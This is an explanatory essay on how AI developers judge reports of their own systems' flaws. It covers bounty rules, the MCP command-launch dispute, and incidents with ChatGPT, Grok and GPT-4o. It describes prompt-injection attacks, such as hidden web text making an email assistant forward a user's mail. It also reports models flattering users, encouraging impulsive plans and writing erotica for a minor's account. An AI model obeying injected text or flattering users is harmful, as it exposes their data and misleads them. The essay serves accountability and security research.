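# Who Decides Whether an AI Behaviour Is a Flaw: Developers as Judges of Their Own Systems

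## Who decides today whether an AI behaviour is a flaw?

AI systems sometimes behave in ways that users or outside researchers think are wrong. For example, a chatbot might invent a court case, or an assistant with access to someone's email might obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a web page. People can report such behaviour, usually to the developer (the company or institute that built the system). The developer's staff then decide whether the behaviour is a flaw, meaning a fault they ought to acknowledge, or whether the system is doing what they designed it to do.

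AI developers took this arrangement from software security. For about thirty years, security researchers have practised coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they report a weakness privately to the maker of a program, allow time for a repair and then publish. Many companies also pay for valid reports through "bug bounty" programmes. Security specialists largely agree on what counts as a vulnerability. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), defines it as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Much of what people object to in AI systems falls outside that definition. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of bias, which can do serious harm even when no one has broken into a system, and proposes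 "flaw" as the wider term.

### The path of a report

Suppose a researcher finds that a line of hidden text on a web page sometimes makes an email assistant forward its user's messages to an outsider. The researcher has to work out where to report this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reporting systems that also proposes a common form, found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem, and that even experienced researchers struggle to choose between them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepts reports about its infrastructure and code through its bug bounty. It takes reports of hallucinations, harmful content and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) at a separate email address. OpenAI (2026) has a security bounty and, since March 2026, a safety bounty, and its staff may move reports between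 them.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommend that reporters describe the system, explain how to reproduce the behaviour, name the policy it violates and state how often it appears. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's AI assistant, reporters also supply the conversation's identifier and describe the route an attacker would take.

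The next step is triage, the first review, in which the developer's staff try to reproduce the behaviour. OpenAI requires an attack like the one on the email assistant to work at least 50% of the time. If the hidden text succeeds in four attempts out of ten, the report does not qualify for that category, even though a user could lose private messages in any of those four.

The reviewers also check whether the report falls within the programme's scope, which lists the systems and kinds of problem the developer accepts reports about. Microsoft generally pays nothing for hidden-instruction attacks that affect only the attacker, or for types of problem it is already working to reduce broadly. A developer may still want to know about a problem that is out of scope. When Google excluded jailbreaks and alignment issues from its AI bounty in October 2025, it said it cared about them but a bounty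 was the wrong format, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google directed people to the reporting buttons inside its products instead.

After reviewing a report, the developer may accept the flaw, declare the report out of scope, say that it could not reproduce the behaviour, or call the behaviour intended ("expected", "by design" or "working as intended"). A bug is a departure from what the developer meant the system to do, and intended behaviour is the opposite. Both terms describe the developer's purpose, so neither shows whether the behaviour does harm. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in a March 2025 version, gave the example of an app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends use it. The feature works as designed, but without a limit on the number of lookups, a spammer can use it to build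 a huge database of targets. Google was willing to treat that as a reportable risk.

A reporter whose report is refused has few ways to appeal. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* allow one request for review, within 30 days. Microsoft's own security team carries out the review, and its decision is final. Some developers run their bounties through outside platforms that offer mediation. At HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's programme, reporters can request mediation if their record on the platform is good enough and the report has not been closed for more than three months. At Intigriti, a similar platform, the company that received the report makes the final decision on severity.

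The remaining option is publication, the traditional recourse in software security, but the developer has some control over that too. Anthropic supports the right to publish but asks reporters to disclose nothing about a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a report becomes public by default within 30 days of a request if neither side objects, but only if the developer has marked it as resolved.

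### Two definitions of a flaw

Whether a behaviour counts as a flaw depends on what the developer compares it with. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent is the system's stated purpose, including its audience and expected performance, and scope is the stated limits of its operation, including known weaknesses. The developer sets out both in a model card, a published document about what the model is for and how well it works. If the developer of an image generator promises in the card that its pictures will be free of demographic bias, someone reporting a flaw can collect a sample of pictures and hold the developer to that promise.

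This has the advantage of making disputes checkable, but it also lets a developer have fewer flaws by promising less. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive model card that Meta published for Llama 2 with the sparse one from the French company Mistral, which intended its model as a base for other people's systems. The same behaviour may count as a flaw in one model but not in the other. They propose that developers widen the stated scope as new uses become common, which would partly address this problem.

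Longpre and colleagues instead define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the "violation of an explicit or implicit policy" about safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. A flaw need not have caused harm yet; they use "incident" for events that have already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Because the policy can be implicit, a developer cannot escape a reasonable expectation simply by leaving it out of a document. But this also makes the definition vague, because it leaves open whose unwritten policy counts, and two honest people may disagree about what that policy requires.

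The two definitions can disagree about the same behaviour. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which its edits to files in the user's current folder take effect automatically. Other software on the machine may then run those files. In its bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic assigns responsibility for this to the user who turned the mode on, and says the behaviour "is not considered to be a vulnerability". If Claude Code changes a script and another program runs it, the user could lose a week's work. Under the definition of Cattell and colleagues, this is not a flaw if the bounty policy counts as part of the stated scope, because Anthropic described the behaviour in advance. Under the definition of Longpre and colleagues, it may well be one, since many people would assume that permission to edit a file is not permission to have it run. Anthropic could reasonably answer that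 anyone who switches on such a mode has accepted the risk. But that is an argument about what the implicit policy is, a question that does not arise under the narrower definition.

### Three powers

The developer writes the standard, applies it to each report, and often holds the evidence, three powers that are easily mistaken for one.

Microsoft, for example, publishes its own severity classification for AI systems, under which extracting a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user types anything) is not a vulnerability. It also reserves the right to classify whatever the document leaves out. In September 2025 Microsoft removed "Model Manipulation" from the problems its Copilot bounty pays for, to match that classification. It may have had good technical reasons, but people who report such attacks lost a category of reward because the company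 changed its own document.

OpenAI also sets a standard of this kind for the public CVE catalogue. As a CVE Numbering Authority, it issues CVE identifiers for vulnerabilities in its own products. OpenAI (2025) limits these identifiers to technical security problems and excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour.

The terms that reporters accept give companies the power to apply the standard. Anthropic promises to act if it determines "(at our sole discretion) that a vulnerability exists". Microsoft, in terms updated in November 2026, "retains sole discretion in determining which Submissions are qualified". Microsoft's clause concerns eligibility for a reward, as does the discretion that OpenAI keeps over its safety bounty, according to SecurityWeek. A company that volunteers to pay strangers can reasonably decide whom to pay. But Anthropic's clause covers whether a vulnerability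 exists, which is a question of fact, and much more than a payment depends on the answer.

Control of the evidence may matter most, because without the evidence nobody else can check how the developer uses its other two powers. A reporter sees a handful of conversations, while the developer can have the logs, the failure rate over millions of uses, the system prompt and the record of changes between versions. Cattell and colleagues point out that a reporter may assemble a damning sample from a system that works well overall, which only the developer's data would reveal. The developer may also reject a sound report by saying that the system operates within normal parameters, a claim nobody outside can test. They conclude that the developer should not have sole authority, especially where it alone can verify the problem, and they propose an independent panel to hear appeals.

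### Why AI differs from ordinary software

Makers of ordinary software also judge reports about their own products, and the system works tolerably well. This is partly because a typical software vulnerability is fairly easy to demonstrate. The attack either works or fails, and an outsider with a copy of the program can repeat the test. The definition of a vulnerability is also the same for every product in the CVE catalogue, and MITRE hears disputes that the numbering authorities cannot settle.

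Everyone expects AI systems to make errors. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. Its developer learns almost nothing from one missed message, and may need only new training data to fix even thousands, but a simple method for getting past the filter is worth reporting. Other failures are unacceptable even once. The developer currently decides where on this range a given behaviour falls.

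The behaviour is also probabilistic, so the same input may produce the fault on one attempt and not on the next. If the hidden text really works 40% of the time, below the 50% bar, a reporter who tries it five times still has about a 32% chance of seeing three or more successes and wrongly believing that it clears the bar. If it really works 60% of the time, the reporter has the same chance of seeing two or fewer successes and giving up. More attempts would make both errors less likely, but they take time and money, and the developer can run far more of them than the reporter can.

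Most people use commercial models over the internet, on the developer's computers, where they cannot see version changes or keep an old copy. Once the developer has altered the model, the reporter may be unable to show that the behaviour ever occurred. The developer can then truthfully say that it could not reproduce the behaviour, without settling whether the report was correct. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that developers sometimes reject a report and quietly fix the problem, but consider such cases limited in number.

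A more basic problem than these practical troubles is the lack of an agreed standard of correct behaviour. There is no settled answer, for example, on how closely pictures of doctors should match the demographics of the profession, or on whether a moderation system is biased if it removes more posts by one party's supporters when they break the platform's rules more often. Cattell and colleagues raise problems of both kinds, and note that a decision can violate one of a model's stated aims while serving another. It is also unclear how to repair such flaws. In 2023 OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty because, in words TechTarget quoted at the time, they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That describes the technical difficulty fairly, but it also leaves the developer with more room for judgement than the maker of a web browser has.

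### The judge with a stake

Lawyers have an old maxim for this situation, *nemo judex in causa sua*, which means that no one should be judge in their own cause. The maxim exists partly because an interest in the result can bias an honest person without their noticing, and partly because the losing side has little reason to trust its opponent's ruling, even a correct one. English law therefore does not require proof of bias. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a decree by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won the case, although nobody believed the shares had influenced him.

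A developer's triage team is not a court, and the maxim against judging one's own case would also disqualify the reporter, who may have a bounty or reputation at stake. But the developer makes the decision, pays for the repair and takes the blame. Whether this interest inclines the developer to call a behaviour a flaw depends on the consequences of each possible finding.

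## What does a developer gain by calling a behaviour intended?

A developer that accepts a behaviour is a flaw takes on a good deal of work and some legal risk. Suppose the report about the email assistant gets through triage. Engineers have to find out why the assistant obeys hidden text, change it, and check that it still follows its users' actual instructions. The developer may owe the reporter a bounty. If the problem counts as a vulnerability, a numbering authority can give it a CVE identifier, which lets any customer's security team look it up and question the developer about it. The developer may have to notify customers, particularly those whose contracts require it, and in some places it may be legally required to tell a public authority. It also now has a dated record of its own staff agreeing that the product was faulty. If a user later loses money to the same attack, their lawyer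 will want that record as evidence.

By calling a behaviour intended, a developer can avoid several duties at once. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared set of rules, with accompanying software, for connecting AI models to outside tools such as databases. Under its *Security Policy*, maintainers who receive a report about one of the official software kits check whether the kits for other programming languages have the same fault. They then try to release the repairs and public advisories at the same time, and GitHub, which hosts the code, assigns the CVE identifiers. But the project also lists intentional behaviours that it does not count as vulnerabilities, and maintainers do none of this work for behaviours on that list.

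Calling a behaviour intended spares the developer almost everything that an admitted flaw would require. There is nothing to repair, so there is no advisory to publish and nothing to tell customers. The report no longer counts as valid, so a bounty programme does not pay for it. The developer has no reason to request a CVE identifier, and a legal duty to report vulnerabilities does not apply unless a regulator later disagrees. The record remains, but it now shows that somebody complained and that staff looked into it and found nothing wrong, which is probably easier to defend than an admitted flaw that stayed open for half a year.

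Calling a behaviour intended also carries risks. A company can apologise for a mistake its testers missed, but once it has written that it wanted a behaviour, it can hardly plead ignorance. If the behaviour later hurts someone, the argument will be about whether the choice was reasonable. People who reported the behaviour and feel dismissed may also go public, and a company that knew about a problem and defended it looks worse than one that fixed it. But these risks lie in the future and may never materialise, whereas the expense of a fix is certain and immediate.

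### A cost comparison with invented figures

Suppose fixing and disclosing a flaw would cost the developer $2.5 million, and users will lose $10 million if nothing changes. There is a 5% chance that someone, perhaps a court or regulator, later overrules the developer, which would then lose $20 million in all. These figures are hypothetical.

Refusing to make the fix has an expected cost of $1 million (5% of $20 million), while the fix would cost $2.5 million, so a developer that counts only its own costs refuses. It leaves out the $10 million of losses that the fix would prevent, because those fall on other people. If it made the fix, the developer and its users together would be $7.5 million better off.

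| Chance of being overruled | Expected cost of refusing | Cost of fixing and disclosing | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 million | $2.5 million | Refuse |
| 12.5% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | No difference |
| 15% | $3 million | $2.5 million | Fix |

A larger penalty would have the same effect as a higher chance of being overruled. With the chance still at 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million. It would also help if customers could easily leave. If the developer lost business worth 15% of its users' losses, or $1.5 million, refusing would cost it $2.5 million in total and gain it nothing.

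More pressure is not always better, though. If the flaw cost users only $1 million, a $2.5 million repair would be a waste, but a developer facing a 15% chance of a $20 million penalty would still pay for it. The threat of being overruled leads to good decisions only if it is greater for more harmful behaviours.

The model assumes that the developer knows its chance of being overruled, when the developer can only guess. It also treats the company as a single decision-maker, although the engineer who reads the report does not pay the $2.5 million and may care more about users, or about sparing a busy colleague, than about either figure. It assumes that the behaviour is a flaw and that the fix works, though the two sides often disagree about this. A fix can also remove something other users rely on, and the $2.5 million does not include that loss. Finally, the model treats each report separately,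 but accepting one may bring in fifty similar claims, and refusing good ones leads skilled reporters to go elsewhere.

The developer in the model also has only two choices, to fix the behaviour or to refuse. A real developer can leave the design alone and add a warning to the documentation, which takes very little work. Anthropic did this in 2026, in a dispute over MCP.

### The Model Context Protocol dispute

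Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 as a standard connector between AI agents and data, according to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*. An application that contains an AI model connects to a small program called an MCP server, which does a job such as searching a company's files. If the server is on the user's computer, the application must first start it by running a command stored in the application's settings. The two programs then exchange messages over a channel called stdio (standard input and output). Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs) contain the code that does this, and other companies build the SDKs into their products.

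In *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (April 2026), the security company OX Security objected that the SDKs run any command they receive, whether or not it starts an MCP server. This is harmless if the user chose the command and trusts the program, but the researchers found products in which an outsider could choose the command.

The two sides disagreed only about whether the behaviour was a flaw. Nobody disputed what the software does, because it was ordinary code that anyone could read and it behaved the same way every time.

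OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report*, which quotes OX Security's full findings. Anthropic replied that launching commands was an explicit part of how these servers work, and that "this design does represent a secure default". The month before, Anthropic had given the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. But Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, noted that Anthropic still maintained the reference SDKs, so in practice the decision remained with Anthropic.

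OX Security writes that it repeatedly recommended fixing the SDKs themselves, and that Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". When OX Security then told Anthropic it intended to publish, Anthropic didn't object. That counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, since a company trying to hide a problem would probably have asked for a delay.

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that Anthropic also told the researchers this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change to the file. That makes sense for a coding assistant that asks before it edits its own settings, but it does not answer the complaint about web services that let a stranger enter the command without asking the owner.

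After the first report, Anthropic updated its security guidance to recommend using MCP adapters, especially stdio ones, "with caution". ITPro adds that Anthropic made the people who build on the protocol responsible for securing their own code. The warning may help careful product makers. It also puts Anthropic in a stronger position if someone reports the behaviour again, because it is now documented.

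Meanwhile OX Security took the matter to the companies and volunteers who had built on the SDKs, in more than 30 separate disclosures. Twelve products have CVE identifiers in OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, among them LiteLLM, which passes requests to different AI models, and Windsurf, a coding editor. The launching design in the SDKs has none. The outcomes varied:

| Software | CVE identifier | What its makers did |
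|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Released a fix |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Released a fix |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Fixed their own hosted service |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Added a warning |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | No fix listed in April 2026 |
| MCP SDKs | None for this design | Kept the design, revised the guidance |

Windsurf was the only coding assistant to receive an identifier from this research, because the attack on it required no user action. Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Gemini-CLI all ask for at least one approval before changing the settings, and their makers treat what follows as the user's decision. OX Security objects that people may approve a change without knowing what it contains.

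The company estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable and counts more than 150 million downloads of affected software. Downloads show how widely the code has spread, but many of those copies presumably run where no outsider can reach the settings. The researchers also ran their own commands on six live commercial services, which is firmer evidence than the download count.

### Whose job is it to check the command?

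The Model Context Protocol's documentation makes products responsible for guarding against malicious servers. According to the protocol's policy, a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". In other words, anyone who can choose which program starts on a computer already controls much of what happens there, and the SDK does not try to prevent this. Under the protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a product that lets people add a local server with one click must show them the whole command, warn them that it is dangerous and wait for their approval. It should also run the server in a sandbox, a restricted area with little access to the rest of the machine.

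A reader who builds AI agents for a living defended this division of labour in the comments at Tom's Hardware. The reader argued that even if Anthropic made the SDKs refuse all but a few approved commands, an attacker who wrote the program that a command starts could put the harmful code there. The reader concluded that only the companies that run the marketplaces for MCP servers can solve the problem, by keeping malicious servers out.

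ARMO, another security company, points out that Jupyter, the notebook software that data scientists use, has stored its start-up commands in much the same way since about 2015, and nobody has called that a critical vulnerability. So Anthropic did not invent its standard to get out of this dispute. But the comparison is weaker for coding assistants, because they may read a stranger's text and then edit their own settings, which an ordinary notebook does not do.

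OX Security's main argument is that one change to the SDKs would reach every product that adopts the new version, whereas the present arrangement depends on thousands of teams each getting the check right. "Developers are not security engineers," its researchers wrote in their full report, quoted by ITPro. The Hacker News (2026) gives this argument some support by listing five earlier CVEs that other researchers had obtained for products with the same underlying problem. If separate teams keep making the same mistake, the design probably makes it likely. However, SecurityWeek reports that GitHub's own installation withstood the tests, so a competent team can follow the guidance.

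The case of Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, could support either side. Its makers had already limited which commands users could enter, roughly as Anthropic would want, and the researchers got past the limit. Flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a competing security product in the same post, concludes that leaving such limits to product makers has failed. But OX Security's proposed repairs included a list of permitted commands inside the SDKs, and if such a list failed in Flowise, it could fail in the SDKs too.

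Another of its proposals, which looks more promising, is that the SDKs refuse to run a command that includes outside input unless the product maker has deliberately switched on a "dangerous mode". This would not stop a malicious server, and it would break some existing products until their makers changed a setting. But the function would remain available, and product makers would have to notice the risk before they took it. Anthropic declined this proposal along with the others, but its claim that the design is a secure *default* is hardest to defend here, because the guidance now advises caution.

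Anthropic was not alone in its judgement. The OX Security advisory lists thirteen projects whose makers rejected the findings as expected behaviour, including software from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. The number of refusals does not show that the researchers were wrong, because the refusals were not independent of one another. LangChain, which makes a widely used adapter for MCP, replied that application developers must check their own inputs, which left the problem to its customers. The makers of FastMCP, another MCP kit, replied that stdio launches programs "by design, per the MCP specification", a document Anthropic had written. Once a standard's author calls a behaviour intended, everyone who follows the standard can cite that as a reason to do the same.

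None of this shows that Anthropic declined to change the behaviour because of the work involved. A repair would have meant changing SDKs in ten programming languages and disturbing products that already worked. Avoiding that is a gain for Anthropic if the behaviour is a flaw, and a sound reason to leave it alone if it is not. OX Security had an interest too, since the page announcing its findings also announced that its own products now detect the problem. The work moved to the makers of the individual products, and the main consequence for Anthropic was bad publicity. The full headline of *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* adds that Anthropic "calls a feature" what the researchers call a flaw, and several reporters contrasted the refusal with Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic had just announced for finding weaknesses in other people's software.

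A large revision of the protocol followed on 28 July 2026. It dealt mainly with remote connections and how users prove their identity, and it removed some older risks. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), which relays an analysis by the internet company Akamai, warned beforehand that the new version would place more responsibility on the people who build and run products. Kale (2026), who builds such systems, reached the same view after the release in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*. The project has not entirely dropped the issue of launching local programs. Its security group lists the isolation of stdio programs as a matter for the group that works on connections. In September, OX Security reported a study of more than 15,000 MCP servers that again found security shortcomings, according to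 Muncaster (2026) in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*.

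## What does a developer gain by calling a behaviour a bug?

Anthropic could defend the way MCP launches programs because many engineers outside the company agreed with it. When a behaviour is indefensible, such as a chatbot writing explicit sex scenes for a 13-year-old, the developer has to admit that something went wrong, and people then ask whether it was an accident or a decision.

People forgive an accident much more easily than a deliberate choice. Suppose the email assistant forwards private messages because an engineer mistyped a setting in an update. The developer corrects the setting and apologises, and most people soon forget about it. Now suppose it forwards them because managers found that users disliked interruptions and stopped it from asking for confirmation before it sends anything. Customers will want to know who approved that and whether anyone objected. They will also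 want to know what else the assistant now does without confirmation, since the same decision could have caused many other problems that nobody has reported yet.

Some plaintiffs suing AI companies argue that the behaviour they blame for harm was not a bug. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI and insisted that the death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case", according to Fortune (2025). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against the company calls ChatGPT's sycophancy (its tendency to flatter and agree) "a design feature", and describes the decision to make it act like a teenager's friend as reckless at best and wilful at worst. These are allegations by parties trying to win a case. A company can also be liable for a bug, because a careless mistake may be negligent. But evidence that it knew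 of a danger and went ahead helps a plaintiff to get punitive damages, which American courts can award on top of compensation.

### Three layers of choice

Whether a behaviour is a bug depends on what the developer intended, and those intentions take effect in at least three places: the written policy, the training objective, and the settings of the finished product, including its system prompt.

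In the April 2025 version of its written policy, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) described the document as an outline of "the intended behavior" of its models and admitted that the models "do not yet fully reflect" it. This is candid, but it also lets OpenAI truthfully describe almost any embarrassing answer as a departure from its intentions. Outsiders can test whether a model breaks its developer's published rules, though such tests don't show why it does. *SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to test 16 models against the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mainly using each company's own models to grade its answers.

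The training objective is harder to see from outside. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer usually has it write many answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and user approval, and the developer decides how much each counts.

Suppose a model is trained on only two signals, quality and user ratings, each scored out of ten. A frank answer gets 8 for quality and 5 from users, who don't enjoy criticism. A flattering one gets 6 for quality and 9 from users. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. The two answers tie when ratings make up a third. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

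Nobody at this imaginary company wanted flattery, and the company may even have a written rule against it, but the flattery still follows from the weight that somebody chose. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly explains sycophancy as the result of a model pursuing human approval, sometimes by exploiting the quirks of the people who grade it. How much blame the developer deserves depends on what its staff could have foreseen. The effect was close to an accident if it surprised everyone, but if testers had warned of it, the developer accepted a known risk.

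Product settings are the easiest to change. An employee can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model, and can undo the change just as quickly. Settings also determine who gets which version of a product, for example whether a teenager's account has stricter filters.

When a developer calls a behaviour a bug, the developer is usually comparing the output with the written policy. That comparison may be fair, but it does not show whether the behaviour came from a training objective or from a setting that someone chose.

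### Explicit content for teenagers' accounts

In April 2025, journalists at TechCrunch registered ChatGPT accounts as minors, including a fictional 13-year-old, and got the chatbot to write graphic erotica, according to the South African technology site htxt.co.za. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "a bug allowed responses outside those guidelines", meaning the Model Spec, and that the company was deploying a fix.

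Calling this a bug was correct under the written policy. The April Model Spec gives the example of a user who asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. ChatGPT may write the story but may not go into explicit detail. The example makes no exception for adults, so the policy clearly forbade explicit erotica for a child.

However, the spokesperson made the policy sound stricter than it was. The statement said the Model Spec restricts erotica to "narrow contexts such as scientific, historical, or news reporting". The actual rule also made an exception for "creative or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate", and a story is a creative context. The explicit passages would have broken the rule anyway, but the statement left out that OpenAI had allowed some room for erotic fiction.

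OpenAI had also been loosening its rules. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published that February, OpenAI promised that people could create with AI "without arbitrary restrictions". The new version allowed erotica and gore without warnings in suitable contexts, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Eases Content Restrictions For ChatGPT With New 'Grown-Up Mode'*. The explicit replies may have been a side effect of this policy, which OpenAI had chosen, because a model trained to refuse fewer requests may also stop refusing some that it should refuse. Alternatively, a filter for teenagers' accounts may have failed. OpenAI's statement did not explain what the bug was, and the journalists had only the conversations, which would look the same either way.

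The bug explanation deserves to be taken seriously because models can drift into erotica without anyone wanting it. According to GMX, Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, recalled that in 2021 the company found GPT-3 steering people towards sexual role-play they had not asked for. He said that "no one really understands how to reliably point" these systems in a given direction. So the February change may have played no part in the behaviour. But Adler's account also means that OpenAI had seen this problem four years earlier and had good reason to test for it before relaxing the rules.

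In October 2025 OpenAI went further for adults when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica, as Fortune (2025) reported. In December the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). The adult plan relied on software that estimates a user's age, and the software mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Keegan in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*. Giving a minor access to the adult version would have been an error by the software, so "bug" would have been an accurate word for it, but OpenAI would have launched the feature knowing roughly how often the error occurred.

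The company shelved the adult mode indefinitely in March 2026, after objections from its own staff and advisers and during a shift towards business tools, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Erotic Mode*. In August it launched a separate ChatGPT for teenagers, with restrictions on subjects such as suicide and self-harm (Fortune, 2026). Neither decision explains what went wrong in April 2025. Faulty age estimates cannot have been the cause, because the test accounts included their users' stated ages.

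### Grok's remarks on South Africa

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X, answered questions about baseball with comments on South African politics. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that when one user asked it to confirm the pitcher Max Scherzer's salary, Grok brought up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white South Africans. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes the same thing happening to a baseball podcast that asked about another player's statistics. The remarks stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

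xAI ignored journalists' questions for more than a day. It then announced that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. This differs from an ordinary bug, because xAI admitted that a person had chosen the behaviour and denied only that the company had. But the explanation has the same advantage for the developer. Responsibility stops with one employee, and the company can say that it has already undone the change.

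Outsiders had good evidence of what Grok did but very little about who was responsible. Grok told one user that it was "instructed by my creators at xAI" to discuss the subject, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. Chatbots often invent reasons for their own behaviour, so this proved little at the time, though xAI later confirmed that there had been an instruction. AFP also noted that xAI's owner, Musk, who was born in South Africa, had accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". The change therefore matched his known opinions, which would fit an order from someone senior, but would equally fit an employee hoping to please Musk or one wanting to embarrass him.

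xAI's version is quite believable. The company said that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). One person with the right access can edit a prompt, and the result was so clumsy that it is hard to imagine anyone testing it first. A company that wanted to spread this idea would presumably have kept it out of conversations about baseball.

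Even so, the statement left out the most important facts. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter noted in *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* that xAI did not name the employee, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that the company did not disclose what had happened to the people involved. A skipped review also does not settle whether the change was unauthorised in the ordinary sense, because a senior person can approve something informally and leave the paperwork undone. There is no public evidence that anyone did so here, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

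xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor the chatbot around the clock, according to Gonzales, who covered the incident for eWeek. Publishing the prompts was the most useful of these promises, since it lets outsiders read instructions that they previously had to guess at. They still have to trust that the published text is the one in use, and it tells them nothing about training. European regulators have since opened investigations into Grok over antisemitic content and sexualised images, as PBS reported, though nothing links those problems to the edit of May 2025.

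### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI handled its other embarrassment that spring differently. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the chatbot praised almost anything they told it. It also encouraged users' anger, doubts and impulsive plans, which worried OpenAI more than the praise. Staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the effect, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

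OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and gave few details. On 2 May the company published a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. As in the earlier two-signal example, the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

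OpenAI also described how it decided to launch. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway, which it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that the assistant should not say yes to everything "like a sycophant", so it could truthfully call the behaviour unintended. It did, and it also explained which of its own choices had led to the behaviour.

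The programmer Simon Willison had found the first explanation thin, but Willison (2025) praised the second and compared it to a good engineering report after a system failure. He also called the incident a "personality bug", so people with no stake in the matter use the word too. A developer who says "bug" is therefore not necessarily trying to hide something.

At the time, outsiders could read the flattering conversations but could not see the training signals or test results, so everything they knew about the cause came from OpenAI. More emerged in November 2025, when The New York Times published its investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The newspaper had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

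Its findings, as The Decoder summarises them, reflect worse on the company. In trials of several versions, one known internally as "HH" did best because its users returned more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers approved it to improve engagement. OpenAI had written in its own account that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing.

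These two versions are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the team raised its concern outside the formal tests, or some employees remembered their warnings in hindsight as clearer than they were. But if the newspaper is right, OpenAI was open about the mechanism but understated what it had known beforehand. It was also vague about why the trial results looked so good. It listed usage patterns among the things it measures in such trials but wrote that users liked the model, and a person can return to a chatbot every day without being better off for it.

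OpenAI did not get rid of the problem by restoring the March version, which had sycophancy issues of its own, according to The Decoder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that company leaders began receiving strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. OpenAI described a bad update that lasted a few days, but the problem probably began before that update and continued after it was withdrawn.

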